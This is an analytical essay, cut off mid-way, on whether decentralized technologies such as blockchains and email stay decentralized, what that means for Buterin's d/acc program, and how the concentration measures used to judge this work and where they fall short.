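# Does decentralized technology stay decentralized? The record of blockchains and open internet protocols, and what it means for d/acc

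## What does d/acc assume about decentralization?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a program to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, indoor air cleaning and secure software. Its supporters want this protection to work without giving any government, company or committee more power than it already has. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023 in the essay *My techno-optimism* and developed it further in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want nearly all technology to advance as fast as possible.

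d/acc relies on decentralization, which means that no small group can decide, block or alter what a system does. Engineers designed email, the web, Bitcoin and Ethereum to run without a central operator, and these systems are now old enough for anyone to check who runs them. The answer matters for d/acc because the program asks people to depend on similar systems for their safety. If control over such systems tends to return to a few operators, the defenses d/acc proposes may become centralized too.

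### What the program asks for

Buterin wrote the first essay a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "techno-optimist manifesto", a call for faster technological growth through markets. Buterin agreed that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm, but not that the pursuit of profit would lead to the right inventions. The "d" in d/acc stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential", a term from an older proposal in the effective altruism movement to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. His 2025 essay calls for building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense, without handing more power to central authorities. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs and tools that help people sort true claims from false ones.

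A story set in 2042 illustrates d/acc. Within a day of a new virus appearing, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it, and within weeks any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. An AI assistant running on its owner's device guides a person with a weak immune system to the safest restaurants, using readings that thousands of other people share under cryptographic protection. About 60 percent of people follow a simple routine (a mask if the tester beeps, home if they test positive), and the outbreak ends without a lockdown or mandate.

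Buterin's most direct argument for decentralization in d/acc is that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so the WHO's delay is the stronger example. In 2023 he also cited OpenAI, whose five-person board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not explain its grounds, and then lost the fight with its own staff. He saw this as part of a wider habit of giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

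His second reason concerns AI in particular. Old empires were hard to run from the capital because rulers had limited attention and their agents were far away. Cheap surveillance, with AI to interpret it, weakens both limits, and robot armies would remove the soldiers who might refuse an order. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher at the Astera Institute, admits to having largely missed this last point. Wars have so far needed some consent from the people who fight them, and they may stop needing it. Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed ten years for everyone or given to one body ten years before anyone else. Most respondents chose delay in all nine. He concedes that each poll was small, and the respondents selected themselves, so the results reflect his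 readers' views more than the public's.

d/acc also relies on a brief but important historical argument. Buterin infers that free and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy, and that rule by the strongest is the likely result where it is hard. Mountains protected Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states, and both places kept an unusual amount of freedom. The open steppe of Eurasia favored attackers, and its politics tended toward conquest. A few hand-picked regions are not enough to establish the pattern, and Buterin mentions a counterexample. In 2025 he wrote that he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like the lords and castles of feudal Europe. Castles were excellent defenses, but they gave their owners control over the surrounding villages. Whether defense spreads power therefore also depends on who controls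 it, which is why d/acc has to specify "decentralized" as well as "defensive."

Buterin makes the same point by removing one part of the program at a time. Decentralized acceleration without the emphasis on defense leaves everyone exposed until some protector takes permanent control. Defense under central control leaves people unprotected from the controller. Decentralized defense without acceleration loses to whoever cheats and advances anyway.

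### Blockchains, tokens and votes

Buterin's experience of building decentralized systems comes from Ethereum, and much of the best evidence about whether such systems last comes from blockchains, because their records are public. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep in full and extend by shared rules, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A token is a unit recorded on the ledger that people can own and transfer. Some tokens serve as money and some as voting shares.

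A blockchain's rules determine who adds the next batch of entries, called a block. In mining, which Bitcoin uses, computers race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the block and collects new coins. In staking, which Ethereum now uses, people lock up tokens as a deposit, and the software picks one of them to add the block, with a chance roughly proportional to the size of their deposit. Stakers who break certain rules lose part of their deposit. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a project whose members control its funds and rules by voting, usually with one vote per token.

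Mining assigns influence based on computing power, and staking and most DAOs assign it based on money, rather than giving each person an equal say. The designers avoided one vote per account because one person can pose as thousands on an open network, so whoever made the most accounts would control the system. But weighting by computing power or money lets people buy influence from the first day, and a large number of machines or accounts doesn't prove that there are many owners.

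### Three claims inside one hope

The hope that decentralizing a technology spreads power, and keeps it spread, contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Engineers can build a useful technology that works without a center (the construction claim).
2. It stays that way when many people use it and firms compete to profit from it (the durability claim).
3. Where the machinery is dispersed, power over people is dispersed too (the power claim).

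Much of the argument about decentralization goes wrong because people switch between meanings of the word or don't say which part of a system they mean. In an essay on the blog of the P2P Foundation, a group that studies peer-to-peer cooperation, the author asks anyone who makes strong claims about decentralization to name the distinct activities the word covers. Otherwise, the author warns, "whack-a-mole centralization" will keep surprising us, as people decentralize one layer and control becomes concentrated in another. For example, thousands of computers might validate a blockchain while most users reach it through one company's servers.

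The construction claim is the easiest to check. A working system supports it if strangers can join without permission and the system keeps running when any one participant, including its developers, quits or turns hostile. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin stresses real usability and decentralization over winning 'next meta'* (2026) reports that Buterin urged Ethereum developers to build applications that are "actually decentralized" and can survive censorship, outside interference and their developers' departure. His urging suggests that most applications don't yet meet this standard. Systems that are called decentralized would count against the claim if they stop when one firm's server stops, or if their founders hold a key that lets them change the rules.

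A single snapshot can't show whether decentralization lasts. The evidence has to track the same layer, by the same measure, as users and money grow. If the largest operators' share holds steady or falls during that growth, that supports the claim that decentralization lasts, while a steady rise counts against it. But a large share is not the same as control. If half of all miners route their work through one service but can leave it in an afternoon, its operator has less power than the share suggests. A rising share is strong evidence against the claim when the operator can also block other people, change the terms or set a price, and those people have no practical alternative. A result between success and failure is also possible, where control stays dispersed only because somebody keeps working to disperse it.

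Testing the power claim requires evidence about people, which counts of machines cannot provide. Supporting evidence would include votes that the largest holders lost, payments or messages that got through despite a government's or company's attempts to stop them, and ownership that is actually broad. Evidence against it would include many nominally separate machines with one owner, or open votes that a handful of accounts always decide. A single operator bound by strict law, or whose customers can easily leave, may also have less power over people than a dispersed network with three rich owners. Nielsen has a broader worry. He considers d/acc, like effective altruism and e/acc, a form of technocratic capitalism, under which people may benefit greatly from technology that others impose on them. But he finds Buterin's version much less inclined than its rivals toward grand top-down plans.

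D/acc needs all three claims to hold in some form. In the 2042 story, the outcome depends on the update to the air testers, and Buterin does not say who writes it. If one company comes to supply the software for nearly every tester, that company decides which viruses the public can detect, even though the testers are as widely scattered as before.

### What Buterin actually claims

Some of Ethereum's early appeal rested on the hope that decentralized technology would simply stay decentralized. The publisher of *Proof of Stake*, a collection of Vitalik Buterin's essays, describes his founding proposal as extending what Bitcoin did for currency, which was to replace government and corporate power with power that users share. The description doesn't suggest that keeping power shared might take work.

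Buterin himself was already more guarded in 2023. He wrote that his years in Ethereum made him doubt the stability of having many companies build AIs that balance each other, a popular proposal for avoiding a single dominant AI. He noted that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, and that email, though designed as an open system, had become an oligopoly in practice. He also told Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that if AI systems improve faster than exponentially, a small lead widens by itself.

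Buterin's best example of success comes with the same warning. The computers that validate Ethereum run one of several independently written programs, and a fault in a program that most of them share could disrupt the whole network. One of these programs, Prysm, once ran on more than 70 percent of the network, but its share had fallen below 45 percent by late 2023. Buterin denied that the market alone had caused this drop and credited "human intention and coordinated action". The example covers only one layer of one system, and Buterin is an interested party. Still, his view requires cases like this, in which people notice that control has concentrated and act to reduce it.

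Buterin has since conceded more. According to a forum summary of *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (Buterin, 2023), he mainly blames rising transaction fees for Ethereum's drift from its original aims, because only gamblers are still willing to pay when a transaction costs over $100. In this case, Ethereum's own popularity caused the drift, which bears directly on whether decentralization lasts. His December 2025 essay *Balance of power* argues that control over technology now spreads less than it used to and that people must make it spread. *Buterin Advocates a Return to Ethereum's Core Values* (ForkLog, 2026) reports that a few weeks later he declared 2026 the year to "take back lost ground" in self-sovereignty and trustlessness, meaning users' ability to hold their own assets and check the ledger without relying on a middleman. The practical steps he listed included making it easier "once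 again" to run a full copy of the chain at home.

Evidence that email or Bitcoin mining has become concentrated therefore refutes the hope in the publisher's description, but Buterin had already granted most of this. Commentators have not always distinguished that hope from Buterin's own position. A columnist at Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reads d/acc as a new label for the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism, which makes d/acc sound like the older hope. Yet the same column reports Buterin's point about natural monopolies and calls it uncontroversial.

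Buterin's guarded view is hard to prove wrong, a weakness the naive view doesn't have. Whenever control concentrates, a defender can say that nobody tried hard enough. A fair test needs cases where capable people saw the problem and worked on it for years. We can then check whether the largest operators' share fell, whether it stayed down, and what the effort required. Ethereum has several such cases.

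It is also unclear who would do the work of keeping technology decentralized outside Ethereum. Ethereum has a great deal of money and a community that cares about decentralization. A maker of air testers or vaccines may have neither, and Buterin acknowledges that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He reports that the leading projects in most of the fields he wants to speed up are proprietary. Nielsen had already observed that Buterin's 2023 essay never specifies how markets would have to change for the right technologies to win, and he compared safety to other public goods that markets undersupply. Buterin's main answer in 2025 is new ways of funding such goods, which he describes as still under development. Until someone pays for the work of keeping these technologies decentralized, d/acc assumes that volunteers will do it.

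## How is decentralization measured, and what do the long-run measurements show?

Several groups have measured how decentralized blockchains are, some over many years, mostly with statistics from economics and information theory. Their results depend on which layer they examine, which statistic they choose and how they decide whether two accounts belong to one owner.

### The layers of a system

Jonak, an analyst at the University of Warsaw's DELab, summarizes three senses of decentralization that Buterin distinguished in 2017. A system is architecturally decentralized if it runs on many computers, politically decentralized if many people control those computers or what they run, and logically decentralized if its data and rules are split up rather than forming one whole. A company with data centers on four continents is architecturally decentralized but politically centralized. A blockchain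 is logically centralized by design because its computers all keep the same ledger.

*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from a16z, a venture capital firm with large cryptocurrency funds, argues that only the political sense of "decentralization" is worth keeping, because engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense. The political sense fits d/acc, which is concerned with power. But it is still too broad to measure, since a person can gain power over a blockchain by making its machines, writing its software or owning its tokens.

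The survey *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) divides a blockchain into eight layers and identifies, for each layer, a resource and the parties who might control it.

| Layer | What can become concentrated | Who gains control if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The machines behind mining or staking | Chip makers, cloud providers |
| Software | The programs that participants and wallets run | Developers of those programs |
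| Network | The links through which computers find each other | Operators of entry points and bridges |
| Operators | The power to add blocks | Mining pools, large stakers |
| Ownership | Tokens and the markets for them | Large holders, exchanges |
| Access | Users' connections to the ledger | Companies that run full copies for others |
| Decision-making | Rule changes and development money | Leading developers, funders |
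| Geography | Any of the above in one place | Governments with authority there |

They also propose a "Minimum Decentralization Test". A blockchain fails if one legal person (a company, foundation or individual) controls enough of any single layer to break a property that users rely on. These properties are agreement on the ledger, steady acceptance of new transactions, privacy and a reasonably predictable token price.

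A test that fails the whole system for one bad layer assumes that a system is only as decentralized as its least decentralized layer. Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee took the same view in 2017, according to DSHR's Blog's *Gini Coefficients Of Cryptocurrencies* (2018). In *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) accept it for the operators who add blocks, because a colluding majority can spend the same coins twice and destroy trust in the rest of the system. They reject it for applications such as marketplaces, where having many providers mostly means more competition. The view suits any layer that users cannot bypass, but which layers those are must be decided case by case.

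### Four measures and one example

Suppose eight operators add all the blocks to a blockchain, with shares of 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent. Researchers commonly use four statistics to describe such a distribution.

**The Nakamoto coefficient** is the smallest number of operators who together hold a majority. With shares sorted from largest to smallest, it is the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > 50 percent. The two largest operators here hold exactly half, so a third operator is needed and the coefficient is 3. Srinivasan and Lee introduced the measure and noted that the right threshold varies between systems. For example, Ethereum's staking system needs two thirds of the stake to be held by honest operators, so a group with more than one third can stall it. At that threshold, the example's coefficient is 2. The statistic makes little sense where no share confers control,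 as with marketplaces, and it does not depend on how the remaining operators divide the rest.

**The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI)** is the sum of the squared percentage shares, HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². It runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly, and the example gives 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 1,800. Antitrust agencies use the HHI, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026, *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*). The example is at the boundary between the two. Squaring gives large shares more weight, which helps identify dominant participants, but in very dispersed systems the index approaches zero and is hard to compare. It also isn't tied to the share at which someone gains control.

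**The Gini coefficient** measures inequality. It is the average gap between the shares of all pairs of operators, divided by twice the mean share: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), where n is the number of operators and x̄ is their average share. The example's value is 0.35, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. A system with one operator scores 0, the same as a system with four equal operators, so a low Gini doesn't rule out a monopoly. The coefficient is also sensitive to small participants. Three holders with 3, 2 and 1 units have a Gini of 0.22, and adding a fourth who owns nothing raises it to 0.42.

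**Shannon entropy** measures how hard it is to predict who will add the next block: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is each operator's fractional share. It rises with more operators and with more equal shares. The example gives about 2.71 bits, the same entropy as about 6.5 operators of equal size (2^2.71 ≈ 6.5). Entropy can mislead badly when one operator is very large and many others are small. If one operator held 51 percent and a thousand others split the rest equally, entropy would be about 5.88 bits, more than twice the example's, even though the largest operator could outvote all the others combined.

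Now suppose that three of the operators, with shares of 20, 15 and 10 percent, turn out to have the same owner, who therefore controls 45 percent.

| Measure | Eight separate owners | Three operators share an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto coefficient, majority | 3 | 2 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, one third | 2 | 1 |
| HHI | 1,800 | 3,100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.71 bits | 2.02 bits |

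The HHI moves far into the highly concentrated range, even though the same machines add the same blocks. In a system with a one-third threshold, the owner can now stall the chain alone. This happens in practice. DSHR's Blog notes that Srinivasan and Lee's figure of 5 for Bitcoin mining should have been 4, because one company ran two of the largest mining pools.

Srinivasan and Lee's other results from 2017 show how far the measures can diverge. Bitcoin mining and Bitcoin exchanges both had a Nakamoto coefficient of 5, but the Gini coefficient was 0.40 for mining and 0.83 for exchanges. Ownership looked far more dispersed, with Nakamoto coefficients of 456 for Bitcoin and 72 for Ethereum. However, they counted only addresses worth more than about $500,000, so these figures give the smallest number of those addresses that together held half of the group's total.

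Specialists still disagree about which statistic is best. Ju and colleagues prefer entropy because it reflects both the number of participants and the balance between them. To test it, they removed the operators who made up each day's Nakamoto majority, simulating an attack that knocked them offline. Entropy before the removal correlated with entropy afterward at 0.71 to 1.00, depending on the blockchain. For the Nakamoto coefficient, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.97, so it often did not predict how dispersed the surviving network would be.

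A second survey, *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), recommends the Nakamoto coefficient and the HHI for block production instead. Its main objection to entropy is that a hidden majority can create a false sense of security. This objection carries more weight for d/acc because the program's main concern is capture by a few. Entropy is still useful for tracking gradual trends, as long as someone also checks the largest shares.

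### Seven blockchains over 15 years

In the longest comparison so far, Ju and colleagues at MIT tracked seven blockchain ecosystems (Bitcoin, Ethereum, BNB, Solana, Tron, TON and Ronin) over their lifetimes, which is more than 15 years for Bitcoin. They calculated entropy for five subsystems: block production, software development, exchanges, lending and trading applications, and marketplaces for NFTs (tokens that represent unique items such as digital art). They conclude that crypto has largely become more decentralized over time.

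Block production became more dispersed on most of the seven blockchains, but not every increase is good evidence that open systems stay decentralized. On BNB and Ronin, an authority decides who may validate, and entropy rose in steps when it admitted more validators, whom it could presumably also remove. Ethereum and Solana let anyone with enough tokens join, so their rising entropy is better evidence that an open system can grow without concentrating. Block production on Bitcoin, the oldest and largest of the seven, has become more concentrated since late 2021.

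To measure decentralization in software development, the researchers counted each programmer's monthly contributions to the programs that run each network. The work spread across more people for years, then started to become more concentrated, from mid-2020 for Bitcoin and from 2022 for the others. Decentralization fell most sharply on BNB and Ronin, and a single developer has done most of Ronin's work since mid-2022. Contribution counts are an imperfect measure of power, because a person who approves every change may write few of them.

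The entropy of exchanges showed no lasting trend, staying between 2.24 and 3.48 bits, equivalent to roughly 5 to 11 equally sized exchanges, even as new ones opened. Lending and trading applications grew more dispersed from 2018, then leveled off in late 2021, when a few large ones came to dominate. The ownership of these applications' voting tokens settled quickly between 3 and 4.5 bits, whether the founders had given tokens to early users, investors or people who supplied funds. If that pattern is general, a generous initial distribution does little to decentralize ownership in the long run.

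The result for NFT marketplaces is harder to interpret because the paper's abstract lists them among the subsystems that have recently become more centralized, while its results section describes a rise in entropy, which means less centralization. Entropy averaged 0.29 bits before 2022, when OpenSea had a near-monopoly. After a competitor, Blur, opened in May 2022, OpenSea lost ground within months, and entropy rose above 1 bit and peaked at 2.35. A later fall from that peak would reconcile the abstract with the results, but the text gives no figure for one.

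These findings contradict the simplest pessimistic view, that every open system becomes more concentrated as it grows, and give some support to Buterin's guarded position. Ju and colleagues write that deliberate community efforts often shaped the trends, and they cite the campaign to get Ethereum's validators to use different programs. That is their interpretation, and the entropy figures cannot separate the effects of such efforts from other causes.

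The study's most serious limit is that the researchers counted each address that received block rewards as a separate participant, even when several addresses had the same controller. They acknowledge that true decentralization is therefore at most what they measured. The error can also distort a trend. If the 30 percent operator in the example above split its business among three addresses, entropy would rise from 2.71 to about 3.18 bits and the Nakamoto coefficient from 3 to 4, with no change in control. A measured rise on an open network could therefore come partly from large operators opening new addresses. Bitcoin's decline is harder to attribute to this error, because splitting addresses raises the measured figure.

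Bitcoin's first year or two look more centralized than they were, because the ledger then recorded recipients in an older format and the researchers grouped all those recipients under "unknown". Comparisons that start in 2009 therefore overstate how much Bitcoin decentralized afterward.

### How preparing the data changes the verdict

Anyone measuring decentralization first has to decide what counts as a participant and what period to cover. In a 2025 survey, Ovezik and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of blockchain decentralization, then applied the main measurement choices to data from Bitcoin, Ethereum, Cardano, Litecoin and Tezos.

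The choice with the clearest bias is whether to group addresses that belong to one owner. Fourteen of the 20 studies did not, which probably made their subjects look more decentralized than they were. Researchers can group addresses by using public labels for known exchanges and pools, or by finding payments that drew on several addresses at once, which suggests a common owner. In the survey's own analysis of Bitcoin ownership, grouping addresses by label raised the HHI from 2016 onward. It made no difference in earlier data, probably because nobody had labeled the older addresses.

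The length of the measurement window also affects the results. Nobody can observe a miner's computing power directly, so researchers infer it from the blocks the miner wins, which depend partly on luck. Bitcoin produces only about 150 blocks a day. Earlier researchers cited in the survey found that daily samples of this size failed a test of statistical reliability more than half the time, and they recommend using at least seven days. The MIT group used daily figures for block production, so the day-to-day movements in its results are not very reliable, but random noise alone would not produce a decline that lasts for years.

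The Gini coefficient also depends on whether it includes miners who tried but won nothing. The survey reports a markedly different Gini when it counts everyone who mined a Bitcoin block between 2018 and 2024 than when it counts only each week's winners. The first method includes miners who had quit, and the second leaves out those who tried but won nothing that week.

The choice of cutoff can reverse a trend. Many studies of token ownership look only at the richest 100, 500 or 1,000 addresses, usually without explanation. For Bitcoin, one study found a correlation of −0.93 over time between the Gini of the top 1,000 addresses and the Gini of all addresses, so one generally rose when the other fell. Someone who wanted to report progress could choose the cutoff that showed it. Excluding only addresses that hold too little to pay a transaction fee gave almost exactly the same trend as including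 all addresses, and the study recommends that cutoff for measuring ownership.

Liu and colleagues found an even wider range for a single token over 90 days in 2026. UNI is the voting token of Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum. The HHI for UNI ownership was 872 when they counted every address that held the token. It fell to 109, which antitrust officials would consider unconcentrated, when they excluded the issuer's own holdings and permanently destroyed tokens. It was 2,336, which officials would consider highly concentrated, when they counted only addresses that had moved UNI during the 90 days. The Gini varied by less than 0.003 across these counts because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

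The researchers consider each of these choices defensible and conclude that studies should report a range. For questions about power, however, some choices are better than others. Destroyed tokens cannot vote, so there is good reason to leave them out. Leaving out inactive holders is harder to justify because they can still vote. In the period, 71 percent of the addresses with enough UNI to propose a change to Uniswap's rules made no transfer, so a count of active addresses leaves out most of them.

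In mining, at least, more participants do not reliably mean less concentration, and this finding holds despite the differences in method. Ovezik and colleagues used factor analysis, which identifies measurements that move together. They found that the number of block producers moved separately from most other measures on Bitcoin, Litecoin and Ethereum before its switch from mining to staking. On Cardano, Tezos and Ethereum after the switch, all the measures moved together. The MIT group, using different data, found that the number of block producers and entropy had a correlation of only 0.29 on Bitcoin and 0.75 on Ethereum. Ovezik and colleagues suspect that economies of scale explain the difference between mining and staking, but three systems of each kind are too few to establish the cause.

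### Dependencies that shares do not show

All four statistics are calculated from a list of participants and their shares, so none of them measures how the participants depend on one another. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) makes this its main criticism. It distinguishes distribution, in which the parts of a system sit in many places, from decentralization, in which the parts do not all depend on one center. In federated learning, for instance, the data and work are distributed across many devices, which train a shared AI model on their own data, but every device depends on a server to combine their updates.

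Location creates the same problem. *GPoS* (2025), which proposes a staking system that accounts for geography, compares a blockchain with a Nakamoto coefficient of 100 to one with a coefficient of 20. If the first chain's hundred validators are all in one data center and the second's twenty are spread around the world, a power cut or police raid could stop the first chain but not the second.

Ownership can also run through chains of companies, so matching names on accounts is not enough to find common owners. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to measure power, describes an index that accounts for indirect shareholdings. A 2018 study using this index found that fewer than 2 percent of shareholders were enough to control more than 80 percent of the world's listed capital. Blockchain records rarely include who owns an operator, which makes indirect ownership much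 harder to trace. Secret agreements between separate owners leave even less evidence. In *Rethinking Collaborative Trust for Verifiably Decentralized Blockchain Systems*, Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan (2026) consider it practically impossible to prove that a group of operators is not colluding.

In March 2022, hackers exploited a hidden dependency of this kind in the Ronin blockchain. They used a single vulnerability to gain control of a majority of its validators and stole more than $625 million. Judging by the validator count, a transfer should have needed approval from several independent parties.

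## What happened to email, the web and later open networks?

Email is the best case outside blockchains for testing whether an open system stays decentralized, because researchers can count who runs it for millions of organizations. Blockchains keep a public record of who adds each block. Email has no shared ledger, but every organization that receives mail has to announce which server accepts it. Email's basic protocol, the public rules that let independently run mail servers work together, dates from 1982, and businesses have relied on it for decades.

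### Why small mail servers struggle

Anyone may run a mail server. The owner of a domain, such as example.org, adds an MX record to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, to name the server that accepts the domain's mail. When somebody writes to an address at example.org, the sender's server looks up this record, connects to the named server and delivers the message. The owners of the two servers need no contract or common provider. In this design, called federation, users join one of many servers, and the servers exchange messages. Email has worked this way on a vast scale without a central operator, which strongly supports the construction claim.

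The receiving server can also refuse a message or file it as spam, and this step has hurt small operators most. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 essay by the internet engineer Mark Nottingham, attributes this to spam defenses so complex that many organizations would rather pay a specialist than run a server, and to each large provider having its own filtering rules. Few people notice if a small server wrongly blocks Google's mail, but if Google wrongly blocks the small server, its owner loses contact with a large share of email users and has little recourse. The essay was published as RFC 9518, in the series that contains the internet's technical standards, but it gives only Nottingham's own view.

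Sean Kamath, who runs a pair of mail servers for his family, wrote in a reader comment on *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail claims he is on a block list. Berezin, who measures email infrastructure for a marketing company, replied that the list is almost always Microsoft's internal one. He added that Microsoft removes small senders on request, but that they sometimes get no answer or a canned reply.

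Large providers can also change what everyone else does. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which tells receiving servers what to do with mail that fails a check of its origin. Adoption jumped visibly in Berezin's data, and 458,467 popular domains now publish such a record. Only 46.9 percent of these domains request that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. Most of the rest request no action, and 58,064 domains have published an identical minimal record. Two companies thus got many domain owners to act without a vote in a standards body, but many of those owners did only the minimum the companies required.

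### Who runs email now

The clearest trend comes from *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), which tracked 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular websites from 2017 to 2021. The share using Google for email rose from 26.2 to 28.5 percent, and Microsoft's share rose from 7.9 to 10.8 percent. The share with their own mail server fell from 11.7 to 7.9 percent. More than a quarter of the owners who gave up their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft, more than moved to all the other providers in the top hundred combined. Proofpoint and Mimecast, which mainly filter mail for others, were among the five largest providers and also grew, which fits Nottingham's explanation.

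The newest figures show the same pattern. On July 18, 2026, Google received the mail of 21.8 percent of the popular domains in Berezin's data, Microsoft 16.8 percent, and Proofpoint, the next largest, 1.9 percent. By his count, 22.4 percent of the domains ran their own mail server, down from 44.6 percent in 2016.

Berezin's figure for self-run servers is almost certainly too high because he identifies providers by the name in the MX record, which can be misleading. For example, gsipartners.com listed mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like its own server but belonged to Google. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues avoided such errors by also checking how each server identified itself when they connected. In their test on 200 .com domains with unusual server names, the name alone gave the right provider only about 40 percent of the time. Berezin also had to use a different list of popular domains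 for the years before 2022. Both problems make the halving he reports approximate, so the fall of about a third in the fixed sample is better evidence.

The same differences make it risky to combine separate studies into one trend. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (Ruohonen, 2020) found that about 24 percent of popular domains used Google or Microsoft. Berezin compares this with his own figure of 38.6 percent and infers growth of roughly two points a year. But the 2021 study had already found a combined share of 39.3 percent, and comparing that figure with Berezin's would show no growth in five years.

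Counts of popular domains also overstate the two companies' share of all domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026), an analysis from a seller of DNS data, covers 30.3 million domains. Google has 12.0 percent of them and Microsoft has 9.6 percent. Microsoft's share rises to more than 14 percent with the accounts resold by the hosting company GoDaddy. About 53 percent of domains use a provider outside the 20 largest, and German hosting companies serve over 8 percent. Many of these domains belong to small businesses whose email came bundled with a website, and the count gives a small business's unused address the same weight as a multinational's.

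In *Who is "really" running email?*, Toorop tried to correct for this by counting how often computers looked up each mail server through Quad9, a public DNS service. Microsoft came first with 14.6 percent of lookups, followed by the domains' own servers with 14.4 percent, Google with 11.1 and Yahoo with 7.8. Lookups are only a rough measure of messages because computers store recent answers. An earlier student project that counted domains had found that a local company led in each of five European countries, but when Toorop counted lookups, Microsoft led for French, Swedish and Slovak domains.

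| Source | What it counts | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Akiwate and colleagues | Continuously popular domains, 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu, Akiwate and colleagues | The same domains, 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Toorop | Mail-server lookups, 2025 | 11.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Rob | 30.3 million domains, 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | No figure |
| Berezin | Popular domains, 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

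These figures count against the durability claim, but less than people often suppose. Control over mail for popular domains has become more concentrated as email has grown, but self-run servers and small providers still handle a good deal of it. If each self-run server in Berezin's data has a different owner, the HHI is roughly 760 to 830, below the 1,000 at which a market counts as moderately concentrated.

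But market share is a poor guide to power over email. No majority of servers can rewrite email's rules, whereas a majority of Bitcoin miners could rewrite recent entries in its ledger. Large providers have power because each is the only way to reach its own users. No competitor can deliver a message to a Gmail address, for example. A company that serves a fifth of domains can therefore set terms for nearly everyone who sends mail. This is evidence against the power claim, and market share would not show it.

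Governments gain power as well. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues found that 65 percent of the Brazilian domains in their sample used Google or Microsoft for email. US law can compel providers operating in the United States to hand over a customer's mail, regardless of where the customer lives or where the company stores the data. Yandex in Russia and Tencent in China mostly served domains from their own countries.

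### Hidden dependencies, and one company's upgrade

The Ronin theft showed that validators that look independent can share a weakness, and email has similar hidden dependencies. A message often passes through several companies' servers, which may, for example, add a corporate signature or check for viruses. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues reconstructed these routes from the stamps that servers add to each message. Their data covered mail that reached customers of Coremail, a Chinese provider, from May to November 2024.

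Microsoft took part in about 70 percent of the routes, and the HHI for these in-between servers was about 4,000, far into the highly concentrated range. By country, the HHI ranged from 1,600 for mail from Kazakhstan to 8,800 for mail from Peru. The 70 percent does not describe email as a whole, because the sample includes only 105 million of the original 2.4 billion messages. It excludes spam, messages that failed a sender check and those without a complete route through an in-between server, so mail that went straight from sender to recipient is missing. The data also comes from one Chinese company's customers, who may not exchange email with a typical mix of people.

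In early 2024, attackers exploited such links to send about three million convincing phishing emails a day. They routed the forged emails through Microsoft's servers. Proofpoint's filtering service trusted mail from those servers and sent it on in its own customers' names. No one could have spotted this weakness from either company's market share.

Concentration can also help a defense spread. Future quantum computers may break the encryption that protects mail between servers, and an eavesdropper can record messages now to read them later. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested which servers accept newer encryption designed to resist quantum attacks. By September 2026, 33.1 percent of the popular domains they followed had a receiving server that accepted it. Google ran the servers for about 87 percent of those domains, so its upgrade made the protection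 available to nearly 150,000 domains.

By contrast, the researchers found no support for the new method at any Microsoft server they measured, including those that receive mail for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that standardized it. The agency's staff cannot fix this unless Microsoft adds support or the agency changes provider.

Federation also made email harder to secure. Since every server must be able to talk to older ones, stronger encryption on one server does little unless others use it too. In one test, only two of eight sending services used the new encryption with the researchers' server. When that server stopped accepting older encryption but still allowed unencrypted mail, four of the other six sent their test messages unencrypted. The defensive upgrades that d/acc supporters want face the same difficulty in any network without a center, because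 nobody can order all the participants to switch.

### The web's few large suppliers

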